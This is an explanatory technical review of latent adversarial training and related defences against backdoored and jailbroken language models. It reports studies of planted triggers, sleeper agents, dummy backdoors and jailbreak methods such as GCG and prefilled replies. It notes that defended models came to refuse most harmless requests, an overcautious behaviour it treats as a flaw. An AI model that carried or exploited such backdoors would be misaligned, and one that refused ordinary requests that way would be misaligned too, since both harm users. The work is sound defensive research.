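The adversary adjusts $\delta$ to lower the attack loss, and the model adjusts its weights to lower the defense loss. Suppose the replies are single words, and that without a disturbance the model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.05. The defense loss is 0.16, so training has little to correct. If a disturbance changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, the attack loss falls from 5.3 to 0.87 and the defense loss rises to 2.1. The weights now get a substantial gradient from a request that the model was already refusing.

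For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_c}{p_c^*}-\beta\log\frac{p_r}{p_r^*}\right),$$

where $p_c^*$ and $p_r^*$ are the probabilities that a frozen, undisturbed copy of the original model gives the two replies. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls when the model comes to favor the harmless reply more than the original did. The adversary uses the same formula with the two replies swapped.

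*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes targeted LAT with a single objective, the loss on the good reply minus the loss on the bad one. The adversary maximizes this difference and the model minimizes it. In the two-part objective above, the adversary's loss depends only on the bad reply and the model's loss only on the good one.

The bad output doesn't have to be harmful. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) used 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The adversary pushed the model to agree with each statement, and training taught it to disagree. The model became much harder to jailbreak, although this training included no harmful requests.

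### Opening the gate

The gate model shows how a disturbance affects the gradients. The gate opens when $w\cdot h$ exceeds the threshold $c = 1$, and $w\cdot h$ is 0 on ordinary inputs and 3 on the trigger. Suppose that, on an ordinary input, the adversary adds a disturbance of length $\epsilon$ along $w$. Because $w$ has length 1, $w\cdot h$ rises from 0 to $\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the gate stays shut, so the output does not change and the gradients for $b$, $w$ and $c$ are zero, as they were without the disturbance. With $\epsilon = 2$, the gate opens to $s = 1$ and adds $b$ to the output. If $b = 1$ and the loss is again half the squared distance from $a(x)$, the output is off by 1. The gradient is then 1 for $b$ and $-1$ for $c$, so a gradient step shrinks $b$ and raises $c$, even though the trigger hasn't appeared in training. The weights in $w$ also get a gradient.

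Training can now lower the loss to zero by shrinking $b$ to 0, so that an open gate adds nothing, or by raising $c$ to 2, so that this disturbance no longer opens the gate. The table shows how much unwanted output each situation produces.

| | Ordinary input | Disturbed, $\epsilon = 2$ | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $b$ shrunk to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ raised to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

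If $c$ is 2 and $b$ is still 1, the adversary can't open the gate, so the gradients are zero again. But the trigger takes $w\cdot h$ to 3, which still opens the gate to 1. Training has only halved the unwanted output, yet the training loss is the same as if it had removed it. A reader of Jermyn's post asked whether LAT would push networks to scramble their internals so that disturbances stop working. Raising the threshold is a mild version of this, because it makes the gate harder to open but leaves the behavior it controls intact.

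The starting values determine which of these gradient descent does. If $w$ is fixed and the steps are very small, the gradient for $b$ is $s^2b$ and the gradient for $c$ is $-sb^2$, so $b^2$ and $s^2$ fall at the same rate and the smaller one reaches zero first. With $b = 1$ and $s = 1$, both approach zero and the backdoor disappears. With $b = 2$ and $s = 1$, the gate shuts while $b$ is still about 1.73, and the trigger can still add 1.73 to the output, compared with 4 before training. If $b$ still starts at 2 but the adversary's bound is 4, the disturbed gate opens to $s = 3$, and $b$ falls to zero while $c$ rises only to about 1.76. In this model, training tends to move the threshold if the adversary barely opens the gate and to remove the behavior if the adversary opens it wide.

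All of this assumes that the adversary finds the direction $w$. Projected gradient descent starting from an ordinary input would miss it for the same reason that it misses the trigger. The gate is flat around that input, so there is no gradient to follow. A targeted objective produces a large error, but this doesn't help because the chain rule multiplies the error by the slope of the gate, which is zero.

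Starting from a random disturbance helps little. In a layer with 4,096 activations per token, a random disturbance of length 2 typically extends only about 0.03 along any given direction, but the gate needs more than 1. Casper and colleagues compared LAT with random disturbances of the same size to check whether the adversary's search contributed anything.

This is less of an obstacle in large language models. Many use smooth activation functions, which leave at least a faint slope, and a search that takes fixed-length steps can follow it unless a steeper direction also leads to its goal. The model may also have several pathways that can produce the unwanted behavior, some of them already partly active. A model that can write harmful text probably doesn't need its backdoor to do so, and a targeted adversary may elicit the text through another pathway. Training against that pathway weakens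 the backdoor only if the two share weights.

### Where to disturb the network

The adversary has to act before the gate. If it instead adds $\delta$ to the output, the output becomes $a(x) + s(x)\,b + \delta$, which is wrong, but the gate is still shut and $b$ still has a gradient of zero. In a deeper network, training would teach later layers to cancel the disturbance. This is another reason for Jermyn's rule about the last few layers. If the adversary acts too early, its disturbance has to pass through many layers and still look like the trigger when it reaches the gate.

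Since nobody knows where the gate is, researchers have chosen layers by trial and error. Casper and colleagues compared layers of a 24-layer text classifier, scaling each disturbance to the same fraction of the layer's typical activation size. Most early layers worked fairly well, and the third worked best. They used the fourth layer in the 32-layer Llama-2. In an image classifier, they disturbed activations near the output, after the last main processing block.

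Sheshadri and colleagues found that disturbing several layers at once usually worked better than disturbing one. They chose four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound, and later work has largely kept this arrangement. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it to stop models from leaking private information. The table compares the settings in three papers from 2026.

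| | Layers disturbed | Bound $\epsilon$ | Search steps | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Embedding, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, on Ministral-8B | 7, 16, 25, 32 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Activations are larger in some models and layers than in others, so the effect of a given disturbance can vary greatly depending on where it is applied. A bound of 6 in one model or layer therefore isn't necessarily three times as permissive as a bound of 2 in another.

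The search makes LAT require more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, but far less than searching for text. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that their refusal training with LAT took 9 times as much computation as refusal training alone. R2D2, which searches for text token by token, took 6,558 times as much.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation further by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model. The copy keeps the neurons that score highest on a measure combining their activations and gradients. If the scores come from ordinary inputs, a neuron like the shut gate would score zero and the copy would leave it out, so the attack could miss dormant behavior.

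### Keeping the model useful

A model that trains only to refuse under attack can lower its loss by refusing everything. LAT therefore usually includes harmless examples, which the adversary doesn't disturb. For Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated LAT with ordinary training on helpful conversations. For Llama-3, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the same kind of data:

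$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\;\|\;P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Using it in training generally preserved the model's abilities better than training on the sample replies. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest this is because a capable model may already give better answers than those in the dataset. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses both methods, alongside one loss term that encourages the safe answer and another that discourages the leak.

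Merzouk and colleagues used neither in their personality training, and instead stopped after 30 steps, when the model began to lose ability. They also measured how often models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Qwen3-8B, the starting model, refused 53% of them. The rate was 66% with personality training and 99% with standard targeted LAT, although the two methods gave similar protection against attacks. A model can therefore resist jailbreaks partly by refusing far too much.

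Training can also become unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it helped to mix in ordinary training and to add code that handles calculations that fail to return a valid number. Training was unstable when they added LAT to R2D2, and they left that combination for future work.

### How strong should the adversary be?

A weak adversary fails to elicit the behavior, as happened in the gate model with a bound of 0.5. Raising the bound makes the adversary more likely to elicit it, but also lets the adversary force the network into states that no real input could produce.

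It is easy to put a model into a state that no prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them. The activations they produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points will almost certainly give activations that no prompt produces.

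Mishra and colleagues proved this for random vectors and for the kind researchers normally use, which is the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could choose a vector that makes the activations match those of another prompt at one token, but the activations would almost certainly differ at the next. LAT's disturbances vary from token to token, so the proofs don't cover them directly, but the counting argument suggests that they too will rarely match a real prompt. So a bad output under disturbance doesn't show that any prompt could produce it.

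LAT can work without exactly matching a state that a real input produces. Under the theorem, a state is unreachable even if it is extremely close to a reachable one and leads to the same output. In the gate model, a disturbance that takes $w\cdot h$ to 2 corrects $b$ even if no real input gives exactly 2, because it opens the same gate as the trigger. Casper and colleagues see unreachable states as a source of LAT's potential, since they may let it correct failures for which developers have no inputs.

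The harm comes when the adversary can erase differences that the network needs. Suppose the activations for a harmful request and a harmless one are a distance $D$ apart. If $\epsilon$ is at least $D$, the adversary can move the harmful request's activations onto the harmless one's. Then $g$ receives the same activations in both cases, so it can't refuse one request while answering the other. LAT trains $g$ to refuse given those activations, while the harmless data train it to answer. If the two cases come up equally often, the best $g$ can do is refuse half the time. Such conflicts may partly explain why the LAT model in Merzouk and colleagues' test refused so many harmless requests.

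Sheshadri and colleagues found that the adversary could be too strong when they used LAT to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. When they perturbed the model two layers before the one the forgetting method acted on, they had to reduce the bound on the perturbation, because otherwise the adversary kept the model from forgetting. Jermyn predicted this easily noticed failure.

One response is to restrict the disturbance to states that resemble natural ones. Casper and colleagues clipped disturbed activations to the range of activations across all neurons in the batch. Limiting each neuron to its own usual range would be stricter, but it would prevent the adversary from activating a neuron that stays at zero without a trigger.

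Scaling the bound to allow larger disturbances in neurons that vary more has the same drawback, because a gate that stays shut on ordinary inputs may depend on a neuron that hardly varies. Casper and colleagues tried this scaling, which seems natural because activations differ so much in scale. They set a minimum so that the adversary could still disturb neurons that hardly vary. The scaled bound made no clear difference to their results. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a related scaling when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books, and the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.

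LAT can also teach a model to resist only the disturbances it trains on. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) compares attacks on images with attacks on hidden layers in models that process both images and text, and suggests that training on hidden layers may overfit to particular patterns of activations and carry over less well to ordinary harmful requests. Adversarial training on text carries a similar risk, but developers can read the text examples and see what they have in common, whereas activations are much harder to interpret.

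Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and harder to set up. They also found no principled way to choose the bound on the perturbation. Researchers try many settings and keep those that do best on a test. This works for a planted backdoor because the researchers know the trigger and can check whether the model still responds to it. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor can raise the bound until the model starts to lose ordinary abilities, but has no direct way to tell whether the adversary has activated the backdoor.

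## Does latent adversarial training remove backdoors whose trigger is unknown?

Researchers test this by planting a backdoor, training the model without showing it the trigger, and checking whether the trigger still works. The results are mixed when the training also uses no information about the unwanted behavior, and much better when developers can supply a rough example of that behavior.

### Eight backdoors in each of three networks

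Casper and colleagues used untargeted LAT, whose adversary searches only for disturbances that raise the loss on the good output. They fine-tuned an image classifier, a text classifier and the chat model Llama-2-7B on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors in each. They then fine-tuned each network on clean data in three ways: with LAT, with adversarial training, and with random disturbances of the same size as LAT's. For text, the adversarial training altered embeddings rather than words, so none of the three methods searched for actual text.

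A network can stop responding to a trigger simply because training has damaged it. Casper and colleagues therefore tried many perturbation bounds, saved the network at several points in each run, and plotted the change in its performance on ordinary inputs and on triggered ones. A saved network is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other did better on both kinds of input. The area under this frontier measures how good the available trade-offs between the two are.

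The image classifier, a standard network called ResNet-50, had eight triggers that each made it give a wrong label. Four were 64-by-64-pixel patches added to an image, and four were natural features that already appear in some photographs. After one pass through clean training images, LAT produced every point on the frontier for both kinds of trigger. LAT's improvement in the area was 68% larger than adversarial training's for patches, but only 1.5% larger for natural features.

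The natural features were probably easier for every method. When a clean photograph happens to contain the feature, training pairs the trigger with the right label, so even ordinary training can correct that backdoor, whereas a patch never appears in a clean photograph. If this is the reason, LAT helped most where the trigger was missing from the training distribution, which is the case it is meant for.

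LAT's advantage was just as small in the text classifier, which learned to recognize injuries from the passages in Redwood's project. Each of the eight backdoors was a single mislabeled passage that the researchers copied 250 times into the training data, so the network had more or less memorized the wrong answers. LAT improved the area by 1.0% more than adversarial training. It did best among the networks that balanced the two goals most evenly, but it wasn't ahead along the whole frontier.

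All of these percentages compare one method with another, so they don't measure how many backdoors survived. The frontier also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because it includes only the best networks from many runs, and a developer couldn't identify those without the trigger.

### Runs that strengthened a backdoor

The results for Llama-2 were less encouraging. Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They poisoned 25 of the desirable ones for each of eight keywords, to teach the model to follow each keyword with a particular nonsense string. They then trained it on desirable examples alone and measured its loss on the nonsense strings. This loss should have risen if the model was forgetting the strings.

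They ran the experiment twice, with the same keywords and strings but conversations from two different datasets. With Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, LAT beat adversarial training. With BeaverTails, adversarial training beat LAT, which happened in none of their other experiments. These results give little guidance to a developer who has to choose between the methods without knowing the trigger.

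In some runs, the loss on the nonsense strings fell, so training had strengthened the backdoor. This is called *entrenchment*. It happened with LAT, adversarial training and random disturbances, for certain settings and stopping times. Since random disturbances also caused it, the adversary's search can't be the whole explanation. Drift in the activations, which could open the gate wider in the gate model, may contribute.

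Casper and colleagues attribute the entrenchment of backdoors to poor configuration, which is a reasonable description for someone who can measure entrenchment. But someone who doesn't know the trigger may be unable to tell a run that entrenched the backdoor from one that weakened it.

The choice of backdoor may also have put LAT at a disadvantage. Nothing steered the untargeted adversary toward any of the eight arbitrary strings, so training against its disturbances may have affected the backdoors only by accident.

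### Five models with harmful backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a target. They used five language models, each with about 7 billion weights, in which Javier Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors through reinforcement learning. Each model gave helpful and harmless answers unless the prompt contained its trigger, a particular keyword that made it help with harmful requests as well.

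Sheshadri and colleagues trained two versions of each model for 1,024 steps, one with DPO alone and one with DPO plus targeted LAT. DPO teaches a model to prefer the better of two replies. Both versions used pairs of harmful and harmless replies from Anthropic's dataset, without the trigger. The LAT adversary disturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the harmful reply more likely. Both versions alternated the DPO training with undisturbed training on helpful conversations.

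A separate model scored the replies for safety, with higher rewards for safer replies. The table gives the average rewards for four of the five models.

| Trigger | Original, without trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.16 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
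| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the effect of DPO alone as very limited. That slightly understates its effect for the SpyL4bb trigger, where DPO recovered most of the lost reward, but the triggered reward stayed below zero for every model. In the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, DPO entrenched the backdoor and left the triggered reward at −12.71.

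After LAT, three of the four models in the table gave safer replies with the trigger than the original models had given without it. Compared with DPO alone, LAT reduced general performance only slightly. SpyL4bb scored 3.92 instead of 4.13 on ordinary prompts, and scores on a broad test of knowledge were less than one percentage point lower.

The trigger still lowered the reward in all four models after LAT. For SpyL4bb the remaining gap was 1.1 points, down from 8.4. Some of that gap may be unrelated to the backdoor, since a strange keyword could affect the reply or its score anyway. This explanation is less convincing for ILoveAppleJuice, where the gap was still 3.95 points, about half its original size. An average of 0.00 could come from replies that were all mediocre, or from a mixture of refusals and seriously harmful answers. The mixture would be worse, because an attacker can ask again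 after a refusal.

A red team called Cod had tried to reconstruct the triggers, and Sheshadri and colleagues also tested adding these approximate triggers to the training prompts. This raised the triggered rewards with LAT by another 0.5 to 1.1 points, to 0.69 for ILoveAppleJuice and 2.43 for CalatheaOrnata. With DPO alone, the approximate triggers helped some models, but the reward for GlobalWarmingIsReal! stayed at about −4.4. An imperfect search for the trigger can therefore improve on LAT alone, but it was a poor substitute for LAT.

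### Is this a solution?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". The name comes from a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a backdoor triggered by signs that the year was 2024 and found that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor.

The claim depends on what the defender knows about the backdoor's behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the trigger as unknown and the bad response as "vaguely known". Their training pairs showed the same kind of misbehavior as the backdoor, answering harmful requests. A developer worried about harmful answers could realistically know that much. But a sleeper agent might instead write code with security holes, and conversations about harmful requests contain few examples of that. Optimizing a targeted adversary to elicit harmful replies does not push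 it to activate whatever makes a model write insecure code.

This may be why the results were much better than those of Casper and colleagues. A model that can already write harmful text has general mechanisms that produce it and determine whether the model refuses. If the backdoor works by switching those mechanisms from refusal to compliance, an adversary optimized for compliance is likely to disturb the same mechanisms. The two sets of experiments also differ in the backdoors, the loss and the number of layers disturbed, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from having a target.

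The results may also not hold for larger models, since all the models that Sheshadri and colleagues used had fewer than 10 billion weights. A larger model may have more ways of producing the same text, and the bound and set of layers that work in a small model may not suit it. The five triggers were fixed keywords, whereas a trigger such as the date can appear in many forms, and the model may have to infer it from several details.

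The results from Sheshadri and colleagues are good evidence that targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) can greatly weaken backdoors of a roughly known kind in small language models. They do not establish the broader claim that LAT removes backdoors whose trigger is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues are more careful, saying in their discussion that the results support but do not confirm the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind the behavior.

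### Reconstructing what the trigger does

Even if nobody can find the trigger, it may be possible to work out what it does inside the network. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tried this with image classifiers in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. A *trigger-activated change* is the difference between a network's activations on an image with the trigger and on the same image without it. Measuring this change directly requires the trigger, so they estimated it from clean images, using the activations just before the final layer.

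They relied on two expectations. The change should be small, because attackers choose triggers that are hard to notice, and it should be enough to move any image into the class the attacker chose. So for each class $k$, they looked for the smallest shift $s_k$ that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(\hat x_i+s_k)\ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for every image } i \text{ and every class } j\neq k.$$

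Here $\hat x_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, and $w_k$ holds the final layer's weights for class $k$. The condition requires class $k$ to score at least as high as every other class. With only two classes, if the activations of three images are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the boundary of class $k$, the smallest shift that moves them all into class $k$ has length 3. Unlike LAT, which finds a new disturbance for each example, this method finds one shift that works for every image. Standard optimization software can compute this shift exactly.

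Planting a backdoor tends to pull the boundary of the attacker's class closer to the other images, so an unusually small shift should be enough to move them into that class. In backdoored networks trained on CIFAR10, the shift for the attacker's class was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the average, and no other class was more than 0.55 below. In a clean network, the lowest class was 1.48 below. Iwahana and colleagues set the cutoff for detecting a backdoor at 2.0. They had to use 3.5 for a dataset with 200 classes, because with so many classes even a clean network had one that was 2.45 below. A defender who chose the wrong cutoff could miss a backdoor or find one that isn't there.

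The last step, which is close to targeted LAT, adds the shift to the activations of clean images and trains the network to give the right labels anyway, while also training it on undisturbed images. Across six kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR10, the average share of triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's class fell from 99.7% to 2.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. FT-SAM, one of the eight rival methods tested, did slightly better on both measures. But on a dataset of traffic signs, it left an average attack success rate of 34%, compared with 2.4% for the new method.

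This defender needs the network's weights and a sample of clean images, equal to 5% of the training data in these tests, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's class. The method can identify the class only because there are few to check. A backdoored classifier can only misbehave by choosing the wrong label, and CIFAR10 has ten labels, so the defender can compute a shift for each one and look for the smallest. A language model can misbehave in an unlimited number of ways, so a defender can't compute a shift for each.

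The shift also comes after any gate that detects the trigger, so training against it may leave the detector in place.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

A defender who can't list every possible behavior could still make progress if different backdoors depend on the same parts of a model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting eight backdoors in the same language model and removing them one at a time. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write in capitals or lowercase, or write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The models came from three families and had 1 to 8 billion weights.

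To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues inserted its trigger into 1% of ordinary documents and trained the model to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also disabled the French one. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all eight backdoors working, so further training alone didn't cause the losses.

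The two fixed sentences were the exception, with success rates still near 100% after the removal of almost everything else. Removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected the French one. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence depends on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behavior such as changing language.

To find what separated the successes from the failures, they measured how far each removal run had moved the activations in every part of the network. For each trigger, they compared this pattern with the one produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor. The closer the two patterns were, the weaker the backdoor became. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between closeness and weakening averaged 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. The backdoor usually kept working until the patterns were quite close, and then failed abruptly. This supports the idea of shared machinery,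 but a defender can't use the measurement to check for an unknown backdoor, because it requires knowing the trigger.

Removing one backdoor can weaken another even when the two were planted at different times. The Gaperon models acquired their French and German backdoors during their original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. Removing the added lowercase-text backdoor weakened both older ones, and removing either older one weakened the lowercase-text backdoor.

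Here the defender knows one trigger and hopes that removing its backdoor will weaken the rest. Bouger and colleagues point out that their triggers all had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. That might not weaken a backdoor triggered by the date or by writing style. They also propose that defenders who don't know any of an attacker's triggers could plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope that this would remove others too.

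### Planting a dummy backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They first compared the changes that triggers activated inside a model, using backdoors that all made the model answer harmful requests. The triggers included inserted strings, biblical and Shakespearean language, and particular sentence structures. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between two changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

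This similarity could arise just because the model was writing similar harmful answers. To check, the researchers used a jailbreak made of optimized gibberish that led to nearly the same answers as the triggers. The changes caused by two backdoor triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by the jailbreak. The comparison covered only 16 prompts, but it suggests that the backdoors share something beyond their output.

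The defense has two stages. In the first, defenders choose a trigger, here "BadMagic", and fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain it, paired with harmful answers. To keep the model from becoming harmful in general, they include harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. In the second, they fine-tune it on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with refusals. This takes less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 or 8 billion weights.

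In the gate model, "BadMagic" becomes a second way to open the attacker's gate, so ordinary training can correct the weights behind it. This avoids LAT's search for a disturbance but depends on the two backdoors sharing a gate. There were signs of a shared gate even before the researchers planted the dummy backdoor. A Llama model whose backdoor responded to a long random string already answered a third of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those with no trigger.

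The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse a harmful request containing the unknown trigger. Refusal training uses harmful requests without any trigger, paired with refusals. BEEAR is a form of targeted LAT that perturbs the activations at one layer to make the model begin its reply with "Sure", and trains the model to answer safely anyway.

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
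|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

Each figure comes from one run on 99 prompts, with refusals identified by a simple search for refusal phrases. The dummy still did far better than refusal training in all three cases. It also worked on models from the Qwen and Mistral families, and on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, where it reduced every success rate to about 3% or less. Those two tests covered only the easier situation, in which the defender controls the original fine-tuning and can plant the dummy at the same time as the attacker's backdoor.

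The BEEAR results are the closest here to an outside test of targeted LAT, and they are worse than those Sheshadri and colleagues reported for their own method. BEEAR nearly eliminated the random-string backdoor, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. When the trigger was Shakespearean style, more than half of the attacks still worked. Iwahana and colleagues ran BEEAR with one fixed set of settings and perturbed only layer 10, so careful tuning might have helped. However, a defender can't tune the method against an unknown trigger.

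The dummy backdoor has to produce the same kind of misbehavior as the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues tried a dummy that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the attacker's backdoor made it answer harmful requests. Both used inserted strings as triggers. Removing the dummy reduced the attacker's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but had no effect in Mistral. The researchers call removing backdoors with unknown aims a "fundamental open challenge".

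This seems to conflict with the finding that removing a backdoor for capital letters can disable one for French, but the two results may be compatible. The insult is a fixed phrase, and Bouger and colleagues found that removing a fixed phrase could leave other backdoors intact. Similar triggers evidently don't guarantee that removing one backdoor will disable another, and nobody can reliably predict which behaviors share internal mechanisms.

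An attacker could also try to avoid the shared machinery by training a backdoor to cause unusual internal changes. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their defense against such an attack, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help someone design one.

### What the defender has to know

Features that different backdoors share can also help prevent backdoors from forming. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They found five features that changed markedly in at least two of three example backdoors, then suppressed these features while fine-tuning a model on poisoned data. A backdoor for harmful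 answers succeeded 95% of the time after normal fine-tuning and 3% of the time with the features suppressed.

The method also protected against some backdoors that were not used to choose the features. One that gave dangerous advice to users in a particular country fell from 89% to 2%, but in the smaller Gemma-3-4B the same kind of backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. Backdoors that made a model refuse harmless requests were also harder to prevent, probably because they use the same mechanisms as normal refusals. The defender needs example backdoors, a clean copy of the model, suitable autoencoders and control over the fine-tuning, but not the attacker's trigger or poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor can't use the method this way.

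Knowing the trigger makes removal much easier, though it doesn't guarantee success. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) assume in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* that the defender already knows the trigger. Their method, NEEDLE, compares activations with and without the trigger to find the direction associated with the backdoor, then edits the weights so that the middle and later layers no longer add anything in that direction. It has to protect four other directions linked to refusal, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with them. In one test, removing the backdoor without this protection increased the share of harmful replies to harmful requests by 14 percentage points. Across six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced their average success rate from about 99% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and 5% in Qwen3-4B.

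Kim and colleagues tested three defenses that don't use the trigger, though not LAT. Fine-tuning on clean data left average attack success rates of 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. BD-VAX, which plants synthetic backdoors in copies of the model to find suspicious components, left 38% in Gemma and 28% in Qwen. CROW, which encourages consecutive layers to have similar activations, left 5% in Gemma but 63% in Qwen. With CROW, Gemma also lost 15% of its performance on tests of ability and gave harmful replies more often.

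When the trigger is known, a simple defense is to insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to give normal answers. In Gemma, this almost completely removed the backdoors that made the model insult users or refuse their requests. A third backdoor, which inserted a secret key into code when a programming request contained the trigger, still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training used general instructions, which probably gave the model few occasions to write code. The unwanted behavior may therefore have hardly ever appeared in training, even though the trigger did, so gradient descent had little to correct.

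A defender who knows the trigger may therefore still need to know something about the behavior. The table lists what each method requires.

| Method | Trigger | Unwanted behavior | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT, Casper and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Ordinary inputs with good outputs |
| Targeted LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues | Unknown | Roughly known | Pairs of good and bad replies |
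| Reconstructed change, Iwahana and colleagues (2025) | Unknown | One of a short list of wrong labels | A sample of clean images |
| Removing one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues | One known, others unknown | Known for one backdoor | Ordinary text |
| Dummy backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues (2026) | Unknown | General kind known | Examples of bad and good replies |
| Suppressed features, Mahmoud and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Example backdoors, a clean model, autoencoders, control of fine-tuning |
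| NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues | Known | Known once the trigger is used | Examples of refusal and compliance |

Untargeted LAT requires the least from the defender, but it was also the method whose results in a language model varied with the dataset. For defenders who don't know what to look for, Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors that cover different kinds of misbehavior and removing them together. That would take more computation and might make the model less useful, and a backdoor that causes misbehavior unlike any the dummies cover could still remain.

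## Does it protect against kinds of attack it was not trained on?

A *held-out attack* is a kind of attack that developers use to test a model but not to train it. If training helps a model resist one, correcting one set of failures has also changed some of the computation behind others, so the method's gradient reach extends beyond the examples it used. Every text attack is held out from LAT, because LAT's adversary perturbs activations rather than searching for words. The tests also need to include harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much.

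Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT against unforeseen attacks on image classifiers, but most of the evidence since then comes from jailbreaks of language models.

### The first jailbreak tests

Sheshadri and colleagues used language models to write harmful requests, each with a harmful reply and a refusal. They fine-tuned one version of Llama-3-8B on these with refusal training alone, and another with refusal training plus a targeted adversary that perturbed four hidden layers and the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Perturbing the embeddings alone is a separate method, *embedding-space adversarial training*, which Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues developed at about the same time.

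The table shows how often each attack got a harmful answer.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG (token search) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
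| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

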